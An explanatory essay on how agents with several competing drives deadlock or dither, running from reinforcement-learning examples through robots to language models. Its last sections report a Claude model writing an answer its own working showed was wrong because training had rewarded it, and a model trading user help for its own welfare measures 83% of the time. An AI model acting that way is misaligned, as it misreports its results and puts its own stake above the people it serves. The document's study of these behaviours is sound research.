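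Sarsa replaces the maximum with the value of the action that the agent actually takes next:

Q_j(x, a) = r_j + γ × Q_j(x′, next action taken)

Simpkins and Isbell explain in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (2019) why summing values learned with Sarsa works. No single drive controls the agent, so a drive's values are biased if they are learned as though it did. Sarsa avoids this bias by updating every drive's values with the same next action, the one the agent actually chooses.

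Suppose the agent between the two bales starts with the faulty values, 0.9 for waiting from each drive, and then switches to Sarsa. At first it keeps waiting. If each update fully replaces the old value, each drive's value for waiting becomes 0.9 times what it was, because the wait led only to another wait. The total falls from 1.8 to 1.62, then 1.46, and after six updates it is below 1, so the agent goes to a bale.

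Laroche and colleagues use a closely related rule, which they call empathic planning. Each drive calculates its values assuming that the next action will be the one with the highest sum. In the two-bale example, if that action is to go left, waiting is worth γ to the left-hand drive and nothing to the right-hand one. The total for waiting is therefore γ, which is less than the total for going now. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) describes the same difference between two deep-learning systems. One calculates the value of each reward source using the next action that is best for that source, while the other uses the action that is best for the sum.

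The guarantee for empathic planning holds only if every drive's learner has the full state of the world, which removes the advantage of using small learners. A learner that has only the player's position and one fruit can only estimate where the sum will send the player next, because that depends on the other fruits. Laroche and colleagues could not prove that learning settles down in this case, although it always did in their experiments.

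Another option, agnostic planning, values each action as if the agent will move at random afterwards. Every drive's values are then based on the same future behaviour, so there are no attractors. In the two-bale example, an agent moving at random after waiting is equally likely to go left, go right or wait again. With γ at 0.9, each drive's expected return from that point is 0.48, so waiting has a total value of 2 × 0.9 × 0.48, or 0.86, which is less than the value of going to either bale.

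The drawback is that random movement is dangerous in some places. On a bridge where two of the four moves lead over the edge, a random walker has one chance in eight of surviving three steps. An agnostic agent will therefore avoid a bridge it could easily cross.

A designer can also correct the faulty sum afterwards. In the example with the bales, the value of waiting is too high by 0.9 when γ is 0.9. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) derives the exact amount to subtract for agents that earn a bonus for keeping their choices varied. This amount depends on the weights and on how much the drives' preferred policies differ at each future step, so the agent has to learn it much as it learns a value function. *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) finds that the error is zero when the agent looks only one step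 ahead, and grows with the number of steps and the disagreement between the drives. This fits the thresholds above, where a more far-sighted agent is more likely to get stuck.

### What happened in Pac-Boy

Laroche and colleagues compared these rules in the maze. At the start of each game, each of the 75 places has a 50% chance of containing a fruit. Pac-Boy gains 1 point for each fruit it eats and loses 10 each time one of the two randomly moving ghosts touches it. The game ends when the fruit is gone or after 300 steps. A perfect player would score 37.5 on average, and a random one scores about −80.

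They trained each agent for 50 rounds of 20,000 moves and tested it on 80 games after every round. With egocentric planning and a γ of 0.9, Pac-Boy went straight to the middle of the maze and stopped. It moved only when a ghost came close, and it dodged perfectly. Its scores were barely better than the weakest conventional learner's in the comparison. Its success at dodging ghosts shows that the separate values were well learned, so poor training can't explain why it left the fruit uneaten.

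When they lowered γ to 0.4, the same egocentric rule played almost perfectly. Going for the nearest fruit is a good strategy in this maze, so the low γ did little harm. Empathic planning with a γ of 0.9 also scored close to the maximum, though it had some trouble with the last few fruits and took about 20 turns longer to finish. Agnostic planning did less well and rarely ate all the fruit, because it avoided fruit near the ghosts.

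Adding random noise to the rewards turned a low γ into a handicap. At a γ of 0.4, a fruit six steps away contributes only about 0.01 to a drive's value, which is as small as the weakest noise tested. Empathic planning did better even with 100 times the noise variance. The maze is only one small game, but it separates the explanations well, because the same rule with the same rewards either froze or played almost perfectly depending on γ.

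Although the sum of egocentric values is faulty, it can be easier to learn than the correct values. Laroche and colleagues found this when they trained a neural network on 1,000 examples of each in a smaller fruit-collecting task. Because the network learned the egocentric sum more easily, it could play better with it, but this advantage shrank sharply as γ approached 1 and attractors appeared.

### Sums that fail without an attractor

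Removing attractors doesn't guarantee that an agent will finish its task. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues used agnostic values to play the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, with a separate value for every pellet, fruit and ghost. Their final system averaged 25,304 points from the standard start, compared with 15,693 for a human player. An earlier version reached about 10,000 points and then got worse. When only a few pellets were left, the values for avoiding ghosts outweighed those for eating, and the player stopped finishing levels.

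Every pellet eaten removes a term from the sum, while the ghosts' terms stay the same size. The balance between the drives therefore shifts toward avoiding ghosts as the task nears completion, even though the forecasts are sound. Van Seijen and colleagues solved this by rescaling the combined value of everything edible to between 0 and 1, however much was left, and reducing the weight on ghosts to match.

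In the same project, randomness did cure another problem. The first version kept repeating one bad route because every game started in the same way. Adding random values during the first 50 steps of each game varied the start, which was enough to stop the repetition.

Sarsa doesn't fix badly scaled rewards either. Simpkins and Isbell tested a simulated rabbit with one module for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, as if another programmer had written it using a different scale, the agent that summed the modules' values ended up with a clearly lower score. Their alternative, which learns which module to obey in each situation instead of adding their values, kept its performance. But someone has to write an overall reward that defines the rabbit's goal, which is the judgment the weights were supposed to express.

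Recent work still splits values by goal. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026) trains an agent to reach a sequence of intermediate goals. One network estimates the return from each goal separately, and the estimates sum to the return from the whole sequence. This is consistent with the attractor result, because in an actor-critic system a single policy, the actor, chooses the actions, and the critic estimates that policy's return.

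### When summed rewards erase the training signal

Adding rewards too early can also cause problems during training. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common method for training language models, has the model produce several answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the difference by the spread of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer.

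Suppose there are two rewards, for correctness and for format, and three answers. The first two answers are correct but badly formatted, and the third is well formatted but wrong. Each answer's rewards sum to 1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that this method cannot distinguish answers with the same weighted total.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward separately before adding them. This preserves some differences that the usual method loses. If one of two answers earns nothing, the usual method gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it earned one reward or both. Separate normalisation gives it 1.41 if it earned both. In the paper's tests on mathematics problems, accuracy rose by up to 6.3 per cent, and the model's correctness did not begin to decline after about 400 training steps,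 as it had with the usual method.

They also give the group of three answers as a case their method fixes, but it doesn't when the weights are equal. The correctness advantages are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15, and the format advantages are their exact opposites, so they cancel again. If two rewards are perfectly opposed and equally weighted, no rescaling of this kind will produce a preference.

Liu and colleagues found that weights can also fail when one reward is much easier to earn than another, because the model often concentrates on the easy one whatever the weights are. Giving credit for the easy reward only when the answer also passes a threshold on the hard one worked better than raising the hard reward's weight.

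### Cancelling gradients in training

Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The gradient of an objective is the direction of change that would improve it fastest. If the weighted gradients of several objectives cancel, training reaches a balance point and stops changing the model, but the model may still answer every question without delay. Pac-Boy, by contrast, stood still in the maze because of values it had learned correctly during training.

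Cancellation also doesn't mean that training has failed. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and two objectives, −(θ − 1)² and −(θ + 1)². The first is highest at θ = 1 and the second at θ = −1. At θ = 0 their gradients are 2 and −2, which cancel. Their sum is also highest there, so training has found the best compromise when the two objectives count equally.

Some methods look for a change that improves every objective at once and stop earlier, at a Pareto stationary point, where no such change exists. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that its updates improve all objectives as long as the model isn't at one of these points, and *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) proves that its method ends at one. In the example, every θ from −1 to 1 is such a point, because any move helps one objective and hurts the other. A method of this kind that starts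 at 0.9 stays there, although the sum is higher at 0.

*Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) compares the main options. Averaging the gradients may improve one objective at the expense of another, as it does in the example by taking θ from 0.9 to 0. PCGrad removes the part of each gradient that conflicts with another. With a single parameter and opposed gradients, nothing remains, so PCGrad also leaves θ at 0.9.

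Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Compromise* that language models get stuck at poor compromises when a better one is nearby, because training can reach it only by making some objective temporarily worse. Their method reduces the penalty for worsening one objective when the others gain enough from the change, and restores the penalty as those gains shrink.

However, their test for a trap is too broad. They call a point a trap if the weighted gradients cancel there but the other objectives could still gain if one gave way. This is true wherever the gradients cancel without all being zero, because the others' combined gradient is equal and opposite to the gradient of the one that gives way. By this test, θ = 0 in the example is a trap, even though it is the best point.

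The experiments are stronger evidence. Tan and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to be both helpful and harmless, and had another language model grade the answers. Their method averaged 7.49 over the two qualities, while the older Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization averaged 7.03. Helpfulness and harmlessness both improved, so the gain didn't come from trading one for the other. The older method had therefore stopped before reaching an available improvement, but the grades alone can't establish that cancelling gradients stopped it.

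## Switching between drives before either is served

Pac-Boy left the fruit uneaten because waiting always had the highest total. An agent can also fail while constantly busy, if it keeps dropping one goal for another. This dithering is likely when the agent always serves its strongest drive and serving a drive weakens that drive.

Suppose food and water lie 20 steps apart. An agent's hunger and thirst each grow by 0.1 per step. A bite removes 1 from hunger, a sip removes 1 from thirst, and each takes one step. The agent always acts on whichever need is greater. It is now at the food, with a hunger of 10 and a thirst of 9.5.

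After one bite, hunger is 9.1 and thirst is 9.6, so the agent leaves for the water. Both needs grow equally on the way, so it doesn't turn back, and it arrives with hunger at 11.1 and thirst at 11.6. One sip lowers thirst to 10.7 while hunger rises to 11.2, so the agent heads back to the food.

The round trip takes 42 steps, 40 of them spent walking. Each need rises by 4.2 and falls by only 1, so it is 3.2 higher after every round trip. If the agent took n bites or sips on each visit, a round trip would last 40 + 2n steps. Each need would then rise by 4 + 0.2n and fall by n, so the rise and fall would be equal when n is 5.

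| Bites or sips per visit | Steps per round trip | Rise in each need | Amount removed | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 4.2 | 1 | +3.2 |
| 3 | 46 | 4.6 | 3 | +1.6 |
| 5 | 50 | 5.0 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 60 | 6.0 | 10 | −4.0 |
| 20 | 80 | 8.0 | 20 | −12.0 |

A clear difference between the needs at the start delays rapid switching but doesn't prevent it. With a hunger of 20 and a thirst of 10, the agent would eat about ten bites before leaving. The two needs would then be almost equal, and the agent would switch after every bite or two.

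Marshall, Favreau-Peigné and colleagues (2015), in *Cross inhibition improves activity selection when switching incurs time costs*, point out that always serving the stronger drive is provably the best strategy if an animal can switch instantly. They score a simulated animal by adding the squares of its two shortages, so that one large shortage is worse than two moderate ones. Shortages of 10 and 2 score 104, while two shortages of 6 score 72. With food and water side by side, the agent in the example would alternate bites and sips, and each need would fall by 0.8 every two steps. The strategy fails when the agent has to walk between them.

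Real animals seem to take travel distance into account. Marshall and colleagues cite experiments on several species in which animals made longer visits and switched less often when their food sources were farther apart. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, mice that were both hungry and thirsty chose freely between food and water at equal distances. They made runs of the same choice and switched at unpredictable moments. Recordings of their brain activity showed a lasting goal state that predicted their later choices.

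### Making the current choice harder to leave

The simplest way to prevent this switching is hysteresis, a rule that keeps the current choice until another option is better by a set margin. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 uses hysteresis to stop the boiler from switching on and off every few seconds.

In the food-and-water example, each bite changes the difference between hunger and thirst by 1. With a margin of 2.5, the agent arrives at the food when hunger exceeds thirst by 2.5 and stays until thirst exceeds hunger by 2.5. That takes five bites, so each need ends a round trip where it started. With a margin of 5, the agent takes ten bites per visit, and each need falls by 4 per round trip.

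Biologists have proposed mechanisms that would have the same effect in an animal. In a 1985 model by Houston and Sumida, which Marshall and colleagues build on, the urge to eat is separate from the actual shortage of food. Eating reduces the shortage but strengthens the urge, while the urge also drifts back towards the level of the shortage. With one of the settings that Marshall and colleagues use, the rule is

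rate of change of urge = (shortage − urge) − rate of change of shortage

Suppose eating reduces the shortage by 0.2 per unit of time while the urge gets an upward push of 0.2. The gap between them widens at 0.4 until the urge's drift back towards the shortage cancels the widening. The urge settles 0.4 above the shortage, so a rival drive has to be more than 0.4 ahead to take over. Switching became even rarer when Marshall and colleagues added mutual inhibition, in which each urge weakens the other.

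The zoologist Ludlow had earlier proposed a model in which the current activity suppresses all the others. Houston and Sumida concluded that both models explain what animals do after an interruption, so it is hard to tell from behaviour alone which mechanism an animal uses.

In *Old Tricks, New Dogs*, Blumberg (1997) used Ludlow's idea to control Silas, an animated dog that visitors could play with. Twenty times a second, Silas's behaviours compete for control on the basis of drives such as thirst and the wish to play. By default, a rival takes over only when its value is more than double that of the current behaviour. If Silas is drinking and that behaviour has a value of 10, playing takes over only if its value is above 20. Blumberg reports that Silas rarely if ever dithered in three years of demonstrations.

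With a required ratio, unlike a fixed margin, the gap needed to switch shrinks as the needs shrink. If the agent in the food-and-water example leaves only when the other need is more than double the one it is serving, it ends up making visits of exactly five bites or sips, whether its needs start low or fairly high. Shorter visits let both needs grow, which lengthens the next visits, and longer visits have the opposite effect. The agent survives, but it spends all its time going back and forth.

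That matters if the agent has other work to do. An agent that takes n bites and n sips per round trip can keep its needs level and have 8n − 40 of every 10n steps free. The free share is 40 per cent with visits of ten bites or sips, 60 per cent with visits of 20, and 72 per cent with visits of 50. The limit is 80 per cent, so fairly short visits provide most of the benefit. Very long visits mainly let the neglected need climb higher.

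Rohlfshagen and Bryson (2010), in *Improved Animal-Like Maintenance of Homeostatic Goals via Flexible Latching*, measured this spare time in simulated primates. Their agents had to eat and drink to stay alive, and could groom one another or explore only when they needed neither. Food and water were as far apart as the world allowed, and the longest walk took 212 steps. An agent began to eat or drink when the matching reserve fell below 200 units. Without a latch, it stopped as soon as the reserve was back at 200, whereas a latch kept it eating or drinking until it had stored a set amount more.

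Over 5,000 steps, the agents spent this many steps on each activity, with the rest going on travel:

| Extra reserve before stopping | Eating and drinking | Grooming | Exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 886 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 903 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 957 | 454 | 1,414 |
| 100 | 992 | 468 | 2,037 |

The agents without a latch ate and drank enough to survive, but spent the rest of their time walking. A latch of 10 units made almost no difference, because the longest walk used 21 units. Persistence helps only if an agent stores at least as much on each visit as it uses on the journey.

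A strict latch can waste time when an activity is interrupted. An agent that has almost finished grooming when its partner leaves will look for another partner, perhaps for five minutes, to complete the last five seconds. Rohlfshagen and Bryson therefore tested a flexible latch, which lets the agent reconsider its priorities when something interrupts it. With a latch of 100 units and three interruptions per activity, agents with a strict latch explored for only 57 steps, compared with 1,458 for agents with a flexible one. Agents did best when they kept to their choice until interrupted and reconsidered at every interruption, however little they had stored by then.

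### Slow responses to emergencies

Any rule that makes an agent ignore one drive's small advantage over another also makes it ignore the early signs of danger. Suppose the agent is walking to the food when a predator appears. Its fear grows by 0.5 per step and its hunger by 0.1. Without a margin, it flees as soon as fear exceeds hunger. If fear has to exceed hunger by 5, the agent walks towards the food for another 13 steps, because fear gains 0.4 on hunger per step. If fear has to be double hunger instead, and both are at 10 when fear catches up, the delay is 34 steps.

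A designer can avoid much of this delay by setting a different margin for each pair of drives, as Blumberg's system allows. If fear has to exceed hunger by only a tenth, the delay falls from 34 steps to 3, and the margin between hunger and thirst can stay wide. But the designer has to know in advance which drives signal emergencies, and an ordinary need can become an emergency.

Rohlfshagen and Bryson tested that case by lowering the reserve at which their agents began to eat or drink from 200 units to 40, so that some of them died. They give no unit for their death figures, but the figures can still be compared. With two interruptions per activity, the figure was 4,551 for strict latching and 861 for flexible latching. They then let a need whose reserve had fallen to 20 units, roughly enough to reach a source, interrupt another of equal priority. This cut the flexible-latching figure from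 861 to 417 with two interruptions, and from 1,143 to 472 with three.

With only one interruption, however, the same override raised it from 0 to 60, probably because two needs below the critical level can keep interrupting each other, which brings back the dithering. The override also can't help an agent that is too far from what it needs when the override takes effect, since the longest walk uses slightly more than 20 units.

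Persistence can also tie an agent to a goal it can't reach. Before Silas, Blumberg's group built a hamster that begged visitors for food. When it was hungry and nobody was there, it kept looking for food that didn't exist and did nothing else. Blumberg solved this with a number called the level of interest, also from Ludlow, which multiplies a behaviour's value. It starts at 1, falls while the behaviour is active and recovers afterwards. Suppose searching for food has a value of 30, a rival has a value of 12, and the rival must exceed double the active behaviour's value to take over. It does so once interest in the search drops below 0.2, because 2 × 30 × 0.2 = 12.

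The level of interest can fall with time or with lack of progress. Blumberg suggests using progress when it can be measured clearly, as when a submarine is trying to reach the surface, and time for tasks such as looking for food. A timer is cruder because it can make a hamster stop searching just before a visitor arrives with food.

### A robot with two others to rescue

An agent facing a near-tie can dither, losing time by choosing again at every moment, even if its drives don't weaken when it acts on them. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) ran into this in *Towards an Ethical Robot* with a small wheeled robot that followed a rule resembling Asimov's First Law. If a human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action that leaves the human in the least danger.

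They explain the rule with danger ratings from 0 to 10. A person is walking towards a hole. If the robot stands still, its own danger is 0 and the person's is 10. If it bumps into the person before they reach the hole, the danger is 4 for both. The rule selects the collision, although standing still would be safer for the robot.

In the experiment, a second robot stood in for the human. It drove straight towards a 60-centimetre square that counted as the hole. It couldn't detect the hole, but it turned away from anything in its path, so the rescuer could save it by getting in front of it. Every half second, the rescuer simulated about 30 possible moves up to ten seconds ahead. It scored each move by adding a pull towards its own destination and a stronger pull towards any robot in danger. When there was only one robot to save, the rescuer succeeded in every run.

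Winfield and his colleagues then added a second robot in danger, which started at the same distance from the hole as the first. In 33 runs, the rescuer saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

The rescuer had time to save at least one robot. In a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield (2014) describes videos of the failed runs, in which the rescuer started towards one robot, almost immediately detected danger to the other, and changed course. The rescuer could travel about 10 centimetres per second, and the others about 7. If it drove towards one robot for two seconds and then returned to its starting point, it lost four seconds, during which each of the others moved about 28 centimetres closer to the hole.

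The rescuer changed course so readily because each new evaluation left out which robot it was already trying to save, so a small change in the predicted dangers could reverse its choice. Its simulation was slightly inaccurate and assumed that the other robots would keep going in a straight line, but evaluating afresh every half second let new readings correct these errors as it got closer. The designers could have kept the frequent readings and still made the rescuer slower to change its target.

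Small differences between runs explain the successes. The robots never started in exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment, so the rescuer sometimes detected one danger before the other. That broke the tie before the rescuer started to waver, and it reached the first robot in time. In three runs it was quick enough to save the second robot too. In 14 of the 33 runs, the differences weren't enough to break the tie.

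Both pulls on the rescuer came from the same duty, taken from Asimov and applied to two robots in the same danger, rather than from different duties such as obedience and self-protection. Giving that duty more weight would have strengthened both pulls equally and left the rescuer just as undecided. A margin in favour of the current target would have strengthened only one pull as soon as the rescuer began to move.

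Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out any rule for choosing which of the two to rescue, because they thought ethicists rather than engineers should decide it. That is a good reason not to program a preference for, say, children over adults, but a weaker reason to leave out a rule to finish the rescue already under way, which doesn't require judging whose life matters more. That rule would still favour whoever the robot noticed first, and it would need an exception for when the first rescue became hopeless.

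No run included a rule for sticking with a target, so the experiment doesn't test that remedy. The paper also describes the rescuer as trying to save both robots at once, so in some runs the sum of the two pulls may have steered it between them. A margin would help in that case only if the robot pursued one target at a time instead of adding the pulls.

### Penalty weights that swing during training

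A training program can waver between drives too, by changing their weights. Designers of learning agents often set a limit on harm, such as ten accidents a day for a delivery robot, without knowing how heavily to penalise accidents to achieve it. The program therefore adjusts the penalty weight as the robot learns. It scores the robot's behaviour by

total = reward − penalty weight × accidents

It raises the weight when accidents exceed the limit and lowers it when they are below. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the weight as a learned penalty for breaking the limit.

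Suppose the program changes the weight by 0.1 for every accident above or below ten. At a weight of 5, the robot's behaviour stays the same. Each unit above 5 reduces accidents by ten in the next round of training, and each unit below 5 increases them by ten. Training starts with a weight of 5 but a reckless robot.

| Round | Penalty weight | Accidents per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 |
| 1 | 6 | 10 |
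| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 6 | 5 | 20 |

In round 1, the robot is exactly at the limit, but earlier accidents have raised the weight to 6, so training makes the robot more cautious than it needs to be. By round 4, it is at the limit again, but the weight has fallen to 4, so the robot becomes reckless. Round 6 is the same as round 0, so the cycle repeats indefinitely.

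The finished robot may not swing, because its behaviour depends on when training stops. It has no accidents if the designer stops after round 3, probably because it hardly moves, but 20 a day if training continues for two more rounds.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced the swings to how the program sets the weight. It adds up all the past differences between the accidents and the limit, which control engineers call integral control. The weight keeps rising while accidents exceed the limit, so it peaks just as they return to it. Stooke and colleagues found that the weight and the accidents swing a quarter of a cycle apart, and cited work from 1988 onwards showing that such swings are inherent in the method. The weight's delay has much the same effect as old sensor readings have on a moving robot.

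Their remedy was a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, a standard engineering device. Besides the running sum, it uses the current difference from the limit and the rate at which accidents are increasing or decreasing. The current difference lets the weight drop as soon as the robot becomes too cautious, and the rate lets the weight rise before the robot reaches the limit.

Adding the current difference is enough to stop the swings in the example. Suppose the program keeps its running sum but temporarily adds 0.05 to the weight for each accident above ten, or subtracts 0.05 for each accident below ten. Accidents then go from 20 to 5, 2.5, 8.8, 13.1, 12.2 and 9.5, and settle at ten. Stooke and colleagues likewise found in experiments that PID control damped the oscillations and kept the agent within its limits.

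*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the running sum grows very quickly when the limit is strict and the agent starts out very unsafe, and replaces it with a weighted average of past differences. If the agent exceeds its limit by 10 for 50 rounds, the sum reaches 500, while the average never goes above 10. But once the agent is back at its limit, the average fades, while the sum stays at 500. So if the agent needs a lasting penalty to remain safe, a controller based on the average can supply it only while the agent is slightly over the limit.

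Practitioners still face this problem in 2026. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes PPO-Lagrangian, a common baseline that adds an adjustable penalty weight to the popular training method PPO. It recommends the approach as simple and easy to add, but warns that it can oscillate. It lists PID control among the remedies and also mentions newer controllers based on active disturbance rejection, which estimates whatever is pushing a system off course and compensates for it. For comparison, it describes constrained policy optimization, which builds the limit into each training step instead of using a penalty weight, and comes close to satisfying it.

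Better control of the weight can't help if no weight produces the behaviour the designer wants, as with the courier robot's moderate policy. If the designer requires a safety score of at least 4, which the moderate policy would meet exactly, the program raises the weight on safety until the robot switches to the careful policy. The robot is then safer than required, so the program lowers the weight until the robot returns to the fast policy.

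## Language models under conflicting pulls

No one has shown that a language model chooses by adding up weighted drives. The designer of a courier robot can list its drives, set their weights and calculate a total for each policy, but nobody can do that for a model such as Claude or GPT. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. Each score is roughly the sum of positive and negative contributions from many components inside the model, but researchers have not matched those components to aims such as obedience or self-preservation.

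Developers may reward a model with a weighted sum of scores for, say, helpfulness and harmlessness, but the model can learn habits that earn the reward without calculating that sum.

A language model also can't stand still as Pac-Boy did in his maze. It keeps producing tokens until it samples the one that ends its response or reaches its length limit. If two continuations are almost equally likely, it samples one and continues from there. Given the same prompt again, it may sample the other, so its choice can vary between runs without any hesitation within them. A model wavers within a run only if something makes it reconsider the choice. Models that reason at length before answering often reconsider, because they go back over their work.

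### Answer thrashing

Anthropic publishes a report called a system card with each major release of its Claude models. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes cases during training in which the model's reasoning swung between two answers, which Anthropic calls answer thrashing. In one case, the question was about the area of a triangle.

In the published example, S stands for the area, and the model derives −½S = −12. S is therefore 24, but the model writes 48. It corrects the mistake, then writes 48 again. After several more rounds, it writes that a demon may have possessed it and that it will type 48. Finally, it derives 24 once more but puts 48 in the answer box.

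The training label for this problem was wrong, so the model had earned a higher reward for answering 48. Anthropic often found thrashing on problems with wrong labels, and examined the model's internal activity to see whether it had memorised the wrong answer. An attribution graph, which traces the internal features (patterns of activity) that led to an output, linked the 48 to a "say 48" feature that was already active in the problem statement, before any working. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, which describes a model's internal activity in words. Applied to a token from the problem statement, it described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48.

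Both results come from a single transcript, and the oracle's description is generated text that could be wrong. The timing of the "say 48" feature is better evidence, because the feature activated before the calculation began and so could not have been caused by a slip in it.

A small calculation shows how a memorised answer can keep a model retrying for so long. Suppose memory makes the model write 48 in nine out of ten attempts to state its answer. After each attempt, the model compares that answer with its working. If it catches the error, it tries again. Otherwise it stops.

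| Chance of catching a wrong answer | Average number of attempts | Chance of ending on 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 18% |
| 90% | 5.3 | 53% |
| 100% | 10 | 100% |

Better checking makes the final answer more reliable, but it also makes the swinging last longer. A model that never checked would write 48 once and stop. Each 48 already in the text may make the next one more likely, so real attempts are not independent, but the basic pattern holds either way.

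Thrashing works differently from the deadlock that trapped Speedy in *Runaround*, where the order and the danger acted at the same moment and cancelled. In thrashing, memory dominates when the model writes the answer, and reasoning dominates when it reads the answer back. Because the two influences dominate at different times, they never cancel, and the model always writes something.

### Thrashing without a wrong label

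Wrong labels explain only part of the thrashing. In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports it in more varied situations, including when the model writes variable names in code. The model tries to write one name, writes another, detects the error, and fails again. Anthropic now thinks that memorised sequences in general, not just memorised answers, can cause this.

Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, some 70% less often than with Opus 4.6, which would put Opus 4.6 at roughly 0.03%. In most cases Mythos Preview recovers and gives the right output. Occasionally it gives up and returns something empty, such as an empty list. These cases are the closest thrashing comes to deadlock, because the model has worked out what to write but doesn't output it.

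Altering a model while it runs can have a similar effect. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic built safeguards to limit its use in developing other language models. Early prototypes of these safeguards altered the model's capabilities while it was running, and deployed copies then had repeated reasoning failures that resembled answer thrashing. The safeguards Anthropic launched did not increase apparent distress, and the company later replaced them with a version that passes such requests to a less capable model. Because the prototypes interfered with what the model could do, the failures may not have involved a second aim.

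Anthropic found that a feature associated with panic and anxiety was active during thrashing in Opus 4.6, and that another associated with frustration was active in some cases, but neither is a reliable sign of conflict. The panic feature was active in about 0.5% of training episodes, perhaps fifteen times the number that contained thrashing, and many of these were long stretches of reasoning with no expressed distress. The frustration feature was also active when the model was stuck in a loop on a hard integral, with no competing answer involved.

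Anthropic averaged Mythos Preview's internal activity over 40 examples of thrashing. Representations of stubbornness and outrage jumped when the model first wrote the wrong answer, stayed high while it struggled and fell when it recovered, while representations of calm and contentment showed the opposite pattern. Because the jump came with the first error, it looks like a reaction to the failure, though it could also help prolong the struggle.

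One copy of Opus 4.6, interviewed before release, described thrashing as a conflict "between what you compute and what you're compelled to do". That is a fair description of the transcript, but Anthropic had shown drafts of the card to some of the copies it interviewed, so this copy may have been repeating an explanation it had just read.

### Two defensible answers

A model can also waver because it can't determine which answer is right. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes a transcript about a probability problem with two possible readings, one giving 1/3 and the other 2/5. The model's reason for choosing 2/5 was that this reading used more of the problem's set-up, and its reason for choosing 1/3 was that this reading made the problem better posed. It put the odds at 50–50, or perhaps 55–45 in a direction that depended on its mood. It switched answers 30 times before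 committing to one.

This is the kind of near-tie that made Winfield's rescue robot fail, because the robot chose again every half second. The model could write either answer, but each time it settled on one, it reopened the question. By then, it could gain little by going over the same arguments. If the odds were 55–45, picking the favourite would be right 55% of the time and flipping a coin 50%, so identifying the favourite improved accuracy by five percentage points. Further thought could help more only if it uncovered the reading that the problem's author intended.

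Anthropic tracks how often models repeatedly reverse their answers during post-training, the later stage of training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. A grading model counts responses in which the model being trained commits to an answer and then reverses itself at least ten times. Early in post-training, Claude Opus 4.8 did so in more than 10% of sampled transcripts. Opus 5 never exceeded 4%. Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate of any model measured, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September.

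These figures are far higher than the 0.01% for thrashing in Mythos Preview, so most repeated reversals presumably come from ordinary uncertainty, not from a memorised answer breaking through. The tasks involved also suggest this. Anthropic found that responses with many reversals were three to five times as likely to express distress, and that only about 1% of the distress came from broken or impossible tasks. The rest came up on tasks that were hard or hard to verify, and a model that can't check its answer has no way to resolve its uncertainty.

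Frustration alone does not reliably indicate indecision. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was prone to long, anxious uncertainty, while Mythos 5 showed no unusual uncertainty but was much more likely to burst out swearing.

### Trading one good against another

In both kinds of wavering, the model has one aim, to give the right answer. A test for competing drives must make it choose between things it might value separately.

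In an early study, Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues had models play a simple game for points and told them that some options carried a penalty of pain, or a reward of pleasure, at a stated intensity (*Can LLMs Make Trade-Offs Involving Stipulated Pain and Pleasure States?*, 2024). In at least one version of the game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and two other models mostly went for points until the intensity passed a threshold, then mostly switched. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 put avoiding pain ahead of points at every intensity.

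A weighted sum would produce a threshold, while a strict ranking would produce avoidance at every intensity. But the pain existed only as words in the prompt, so a model that had learned how people in stories respond to mild and severe pain could give the same answers without any drive to avoid pain. All of these models are now several generations old.

Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to choose between measures for its own welfare and outcomes in which it was helpful or avoided harm. The measures were changes to its treatment that the model had suggested in interviews, such as a say in its own training or the ability to end a conversation. It chose the welfare measure 83% of the time when the alternative was minor help, such as saving a user a few hours of work, but only 12% of the time when the alternative was avoiding a minor harm, such as someone receiving an insult.

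The model usually gave the same answer when a question was repeated, so the 83% doesn't mean that it was undecided. Anthropic asked each question 30 times, varying the wording and the order of the options, and counted how often an answer differed from the model's own majority answer. This flip rate was 8% for Mythos Preview, or two or three answers in 30, and below 24% for every model tested. Most of the variation therefore came from differences between the questions. For instance, five models on average chose the chance to form lasting relationships over minor help in 88% of trades, but chose the ability to end interactions over minor help in 23%.

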